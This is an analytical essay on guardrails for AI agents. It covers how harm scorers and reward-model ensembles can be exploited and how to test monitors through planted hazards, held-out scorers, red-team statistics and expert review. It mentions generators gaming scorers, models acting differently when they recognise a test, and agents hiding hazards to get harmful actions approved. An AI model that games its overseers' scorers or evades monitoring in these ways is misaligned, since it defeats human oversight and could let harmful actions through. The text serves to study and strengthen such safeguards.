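An exploit that works on one harm scorer may not work on another. Developers could train several scorers and use the lowest of their scores as the generator's reward, so that it gets no reward unless every scorer predicts harm. In the earlier counting example, a single scorer gave high scores to ten fakes and one real hazard. If nine of the ten fakes relied on quirks of that scorer, adding four more scorers would leave one fake for each real hazard. The remaining fake exploits a mistake that all five scorers make, and further training would still reward it as highly as the real hazard.

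In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models for language models and found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Combining reward models helped because those that did equally well on ordinary test data often disagreed about the outputs of a model trained against one of them. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in the final stage. Some exploits still worked because all the members made similar errors.

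Using the lowest score is cautious for a reward model but permissive for a harm scorer, which is a further problem for a guardrail. If each of five scorers independently detects a real hazard 90 per cent of the time, all five detect it only 59 per cent of the time, and the generator would get little or no reward for the other 41 per cent of hazards. Blocking an action on the highest score avoids missing hazards that the generator does propose, but brings back every scorer's false alarms.

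Disagreement between reward models can also help developers find exploits. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a generator to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. These answers exposed weaknesses even in a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding them to the training data as bad examples made reward models harder to hack.

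When harm scorers disagree, it is hard to know which is right. Developers can usually treat a strange answer as a bad one, especially if one reward model already scores it poorly, but a strange hazard may be real even if only one scorer predicts harm. If developers labelled all such cases harmless, they would train the scorer to ignore hazards that only one model detects. People or physical tests would have to settle the disagreements, which is slow, but the method would direct them to the cases worth checking.

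### Arguing for the harmless reading

A harm-seeking generator produces only the case for harm, so the evaluator could balance it by working out the best harmless explanation before scoring. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guardrail called ARBITER, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to do something similar with requests to a chatbot. ARBITER writes the strongest case that a request is safe and, separately, the strongest case that it is unsafe, using up to 24 tokens (short pieces of text) for each. It then compares them in up to 40 tokens and gives a verdict.

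A scorer could be required to write both a harmful and a harmless explanation of the pump's alarming logs. The harmful one might be that the software is failing, and the harmless one that engineers triggered the faults on purpose and the pump handled them correctly. The scorer would then at least have an alternative to the explanation that the alarming words suggest.

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, each on a different collection of requests, and tested each version on all three collections. They measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe requests a guardrail catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. ARBITER beat other guardrails trained on the same data in five of the six comparisons on collections that the version hadn't trained on.

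One test mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that contain harmful-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless requests and caught 97 per cent of the unsafe ones, giving it the highest F1 in the comparison. But two rival guardrails must have raised fewer false alarms, because they caught fewer unsafe requests and a larger share of their warnings were correct. The same version of ARBITER flagged 38 per cent of the safe requests in one of the three main collections, though some of those flags may reflect different standards for what counts as unsafe.

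The two-sided reasoning seems to account for only part of ARBITER's performance. Islam and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the short final verdict would count for more than the long reasoning before it. When models were trained with this objective, two-sided reasoning changed F1 by −1.2 to +4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, and improved it in seven of nine comparisons. With the standard objective, two-sided reasoning sometimes made the results much worse.

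Two people checked 200 examples and found that ARBITER's final verdict didn't match its written comparison in about 15 per cent of them. Writing out its reasoning also made ARBITER about ten times slower than a guardrail without reasoning, at 0.66 seconds per request instead of 0.07.

ARBITER also quotes the phrases behind each unsafe verdict. Islam and colleagues test these explanations by deleting the phrases and checking whether the model's confidence that the request is unsafe falls. Developers could test a harm scorer the same way. If deleting the alarming words from a hypothesis sharply lowered its score without changing the events it describes, the scorer was probably relying on those words.

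A guardrail would need to judge hypotheses about the world and estimate a probability, but ARBITER judges requests and chooses between two labels. It was also tested on fixed collections, whereas a generator trained against such an evaluator would be rewarded for writing stories for which the evaluator can't generate a good harmless alternative.

### When every scorer makes the same mistake

Suppose all the available models learned about infusion pumps mainly from accident reports. Alarming log entries are common in these reports, but similar entries that caused no harm rarely appear anywhere. A Predictor trained on this material might give a probability of harm of 0.95 if the logs contain alarming words, and 0.35 when asked directly about the update. These numbers are consistent with each other, so they pass the total-probability check. Five scorers trained on the same reports would also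 agree, so there would be no disagreement to investigate. An evaluator could write down the harmless reading of the logs and still reject it, because nearly every similar case in its training data ended in harm.

Bengio and colleagues' ideal posterior could in principle correct for this, because their model of the world includes how the records entered the dataset. It would still need some evidence about the uneventful cases, and they say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to assess the relevant hazards. Potash's results show that a model's answers can be much more consistent than accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own totals by 0.08 log-odds on average and from the truth by 0.34, although some of the error against the truth came from turning words such as "usually" into numbers.

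Shared errors can also hide a hazard. If every scorer gave the dosing-unit error a harm probability of 0.001, the generator would get almost no reward for proposing it, and none of these checks would flag it. Finding either mistake would require evidence from outside the models. For example, somebody could install the update on a pump that isn't connected to a patient and measure what it delivers.

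## What do a false alarm and an empty search tell us?

A generator can propose hazards that aren't real or miss real ones. In his 2024 essay, Bengio treats only missed hazards as a serious danger, because a false hypothesis doesn't remove the correct one from the candidates.

The argument suits the rule in the same essay, which rejects an action if plausibility times harm is high enough for any hypothesis. Under that rule, an extra hypothesis can add a reason to block the action but can't remove one, as long as it leaves the other hypotheses' scores unchanged. In the pump example, overrating the alarming logs makes the guardrail block the update for the wrong reason, but the dosing-unit error can't hurt anyone while the update is blocked.

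Other rules don't have this property. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail applies its limit only to the hypothesis with the highest product, so a spurious hypothesis that predicts moderate harm can displace one that predicts catastrophe and make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose the plausibility scorer wrongly gives a posterior of 0.6 to a far-fetched story in which nurses misread the new display, and the story has a harm probability of 0.09. Its product is 0.054, higher than the dosing-unit error's 0.048. The guardrail then compares the story's harm probability of 0.09, instead of the dosing-unit error's 0.6, with its limit of 0.1 and approves the update.

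### When people review the alarms

Bengio's argument also assumes that an alarm blocks the action automatically. A hospital probably wouldn't tolerate a guardrail that blocked every update with odd test logs, so its engineers would review the alarms and dismiss those that looked false. Reviewing false alarms would leave the engineers less attention for real ones.

The shares under the divergence penalty with b = 0.1 show how strong this effect can be. The dosing-unit error makes up about 16 per cent of proposals when the harm scorer is accurate and 0.8 per cent when the scorer overrates the alarming logs. The chance that it appears at least once in 20 proposals is

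1 − (1 − share)^20

which is about 97 per cent with the accurate scorer and 14 per cent with the faulty one. The tampered update goes from near certainty to 54 per cent. With the faulty scorer, there is a 39 per cent chance that neither hazard appears. The engineers would then read 20 proposals, nearly all of them about the logs, correctly dismiss each one and install the update. To get back to a 97 per cent chance of seeing the dosing-unit error, they would have to read about 465 proposals, of which about 443 would be about the logs.

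Engineers who dismiss an alarm should therefore rule out the hypothesis without concluding that the action is safe. If they run the search again with the alarming-logs hypothesis excluded, the dosing-unit error again makes up about 16 per cent of proposals. Excluding a false alarm is harder when it appears in a hundred different wordings, because the engineers have to exclude them all, and a rule broad enough to do that might also exclude a real hazard.

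Alarms are also mostly false when harmful actions are rare, for the same reason that fakes outnumbered the real hazard in the earlier counting example. If one action in a thousand is harmful, and the guardrail flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones, someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

### The cost of blocking, and mentors

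Refusing to act can be unsafe, so a false alarm isn't always an error on the side of caution. If the pump update fixes a fault that makes the pumps deliver too little of a drug, for example, blocking it leaves patients at risk. Refusals can also limit what an agent achieves. In the slot-machine test, the most cautious guardrails left the agent with little reward. Bengio and colleagues ask whether anyone can put a limit on how much harm avoidance hampers an agent. They describe giving the agent a mentor that demonstrates non-harmful behaviour as a plausible approach.

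That idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper keeps models of the world in order of posterior probability, highest first, until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the course of action with the best worst case among those models. For the pumps, an agent with a β of 0.95 would keep the dosing-unit error and leave out the tampered update, while one with a β of 0.99 would keep both.

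An agent this pessimistic avoids anything new, so it would learn little by itself. At each step it therefore draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that designers can set β to make it as close to certain as they like that the agent never causes a given kind of event for the first time, even if nobody could specify that event in advance. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor are both among the candidate models. As defined, the agent also requires too much computation to run.

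A mentor who demonstrates actions has a different task from a reviewer who judges alarms. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. For example, a hospital engineer might overlook a unit error in the software but still avoid the accident by always testing updates on a spare pump first.

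Demonstrations could also supply the uneventful cases that accident reports leave out. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 0.95 probability of harm to updates with alarming logs, and a second assigns 0.001. If a mentor installs three such updates and nobody is hurt, the odds shift towards the second hypothesis by a factor of about 8,000.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state. After an irreversible disaster, every choice may be equally bad, so the agent counts as doing well. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare their total rewards. They describe an algorithm for which the average shortfall per step and the share of steps spent asking for help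 both go to zero.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, running for a million steps shrinks the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of about 32 when n is 1, but only about 1.9 when n is 10. The algorithm also relies on what it learns in one situation carrying over to similar ones. A pump update that swaps micrograms for milligrams may look almost identical to twenty safe updates, so a guardrail that compared updates by their software text would not ask for help.

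### What an empty search proves

An empty search is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a hazard that was there. Let d be the chance that the search raises an alarm when there is a real hazard, and f the chance that it raises one when there isn't. If p is the probability of a hazard before the search, its probability after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

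With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Alarms when there is a hazard (d) | Alarms when there is none (f) | Probability of a hazard after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.053 |
| 95% | 0% | 0.0055 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.011 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.10 |

An empty result from a search that detects 95 per cent of hazards but also flags 90 per cent of safe actions is no more reassuring than one from a search that detects half of hazards and never raises a false alarm. If the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, an empty result provides no evidence about whether the action is safe.

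Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about testing AI models. Developers usually report an attack's success rate, but its failure is evidence of safety only if it would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model than against a safe one. Kaur measures the evidence from n failed attempts in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

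n × log₂((1 − f) / (1 − d))

If an attack would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attack provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If it would instead succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, five failures provide only 2.92 bits. If an unsafe model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand and a safe model to one in two thousand, getting no harmful replies to a fixed list of 520 prompts provides 0.38 bits. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and describes the mathematics as elementary.

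The formula requires the attempts to be independent, and Kaur expects people to get this wrong. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the result of the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Repeated searches with one trained generator aren't independent, because they share its blind spots. Suppose the search detects half of all hazards and raises no false alarms. If each search had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a hazard, ten empty searches would lower the probability of a hazard from 0.1 to about 0.0001. But if the generator always finds one half of the hazards and never the other, ten empty searches leave the probability at 0.053, the same as after one.

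To limit these blind spots, Bengio wants the system to consider every hypothesis in the human literature, translated into its own internal language. It could then miss only the hypotheses that people have missed too. Even so, the generator may rarely propose a hypothesis that is among its candidates, as the dosing-unit error shows.

Developers need more reassurance when the stakes are higher. Under Kaur's rule, they go ahead only if the odds of a hazard are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to miss a hazard than to delay unnecessarily. If L is 100 and the initial probability of a hazard is 0.1, a single empty search is enough only if it had at least a 91 per cent chance of detecting a hazard, assuming no false alarms. If each search has only a 50 per cent chance, four independent searches would have to come back empty.

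### Planted hazards

Nobody can learn the detection rate from empty searches alone. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the attack on a model already known to have the dangerous capability and recording how often the attack succeeds. Kaur says AI developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

Engineers could test a guardrail in the same way by planting a hazard. They could copy a safe pump update, change one unit from micrograms to milligrams and submit the copy for approval, with installation disabled even if the guardrail approves it. Because they know the copy is dangerous, they can detect an error shared by every scorer, which comparing the scorers would miss.

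The engineers should also plant decoys, such as harmless updates with alarming logs, to measure the rate of false alarms. Kaur expects this rate to be harder to estimate, because the estimate requires cases known to be safe.

A convincing test needs more cases than one might expect. If the guardrail catches all of n planted hazards, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate for hazards of that kind is at least

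0.05^(1/n)

For 20 hazards this is 86 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 59 hazards without a miss. Hazards built from the same template provide less information than independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction under which 59 hazards in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, count as about 31 independent hazards.

People have to think of a hazard before they can plant it, so planted hazards don't measure how well the search finds hazards that nobody has thought of. They may also be easier to find than real ones. Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the measured rate too high. An agent that wanted a harmful action approved might also hide the hazard, whereas the engineers probably didn't try to hide the ones they planted.

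### A scorer kept out of training

Developers can look for scorer exploitation by keeping one harm scorer out of training and comparing its scores with the training scorer's as the generator learns. In the pump example, suppose the held-out scorer is accurate and the training scorer overrates the alarming logs. If the generator starts by sampling from the posterior, its proposals average 0.35 on the training scorer and 0.07 on the held-out one. After training with a divergence penalty of b = 0.1, the averages are 0.95 and 0.04. The proposals have become less harmful on average while their training score has almost tripled, as in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues.

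A widening gap shows that something is wrong with at least one of the scorers. A steady gap is weaker evidence that the scorers are sound, because both may share the same error. The comparison also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to pick the version of the generator with the smallest gap, because they will tend to pick versions whose proposals fool both scorers. Kaur recommends a similar precaution for red-teaming, in which independent organisations keep some test prompts under controlled access.

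### Evidence held back

A reviewer can also test a proposed hazard against evidence that the generator and the scorers have never seen. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates this kind of test for scientific claims. One language-model agent designs a test of something the claim implies. It is given only descriptions of the available datasets, so it can't look through the data for a test that gives the right answer. Another model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent then writes and runs the analysis.

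Each analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. POPPER converts it into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and multiplies the scores from successive tests. If the product reaches 10, POPPER accepts the claim. Without a real effect, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, for the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from the share price in the proof of Proposition 4.5. POPPER can therefore stop testing at any point without raising that limit.

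In one example, POPPER tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. The first test found nothing, which halved the product to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third returned no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the claim.

To measure false confirmations, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. On three collections of claims, POPPER accepted 8.2 to 10.3 per cent of the false claims, close to its 10 per cent target. With the original data, it accepted 58 to 64 per cent of the true ones. Keeping false confirmations this low depended on how well the models performed. Without the relevance check, false confirmations rose to between 13 and 34 per cent. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5,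 they reached 23 per cent on one collection and 78 per cent on another. The most common cause of failure was a misread p-value.

As a guardrail, a method like this would control false alarms much better than missed hazards. Suppose it accepts 60 per cent of real hazards and 10 per cent of false ones, and tests the dosing-unit error, whose posterior is 0.08. Accepting the hazard would raise the posterior to about 0.34, but failing to accept it would lower the posterior only to about 0.04, so an engineer couldn't safely dismiss the hazard. To limit missed hazards, the engineer could reverse the test, assuming that the new software delivers the wrong dose and approving it only if measurements on a spare pump contradict that.

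When a generator proposes many hazards and few are real, most confirmations can be false. If it proposes 1,000 and only 10 are real, testing at the same rates would confirm about 6 real hazards and 99 false ones. Requiring a product of 10,000 instead of 10 would keep the chance of any false confirmation below 10 per cent, but it would also miss more real hazards. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the proportion of false confirmations to later work.

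### Expert review

Some errors are easier for people to spot. Three of POPPER's developers rated 90 randomly chosen test designs for relevance and passed 77 per cent of them, while the automatic checker passed 85 per cent. This showed that the checker was lenient, which no one could have learned from the system's own scores.

Experts could review a guardrail's alarms in the same way. They shouldn't see the scores, and the sample should be random because the highest scores are the most likely to be inflated by scorer errors. A modest sample is enough to estimate the share of false alarms. If none of 30 random alarms is false, the experts can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 10 per cent of all the alarms are false.

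Reviewing approved actions is a much less efficient way to find missed hazards. If one approved action in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain no harmful actions about 90 per cent of the time. Even if the experts recognise every hazard they see, they would need to review about 3,000 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action.

Planted hazards can test the reviewers as well as the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail flags 95 per cent of planted hazards, and the engineers who review its alarms dismiss every false one but also 30 per cent of the real ones. The guardrail and the engineers together stop only about 67 per cent of hazards. If an update had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before these checks, one that passes them still has about a 3.6 per cent chance, compared with 0.55 per cent if the engineers had dismissed only false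 alarms.
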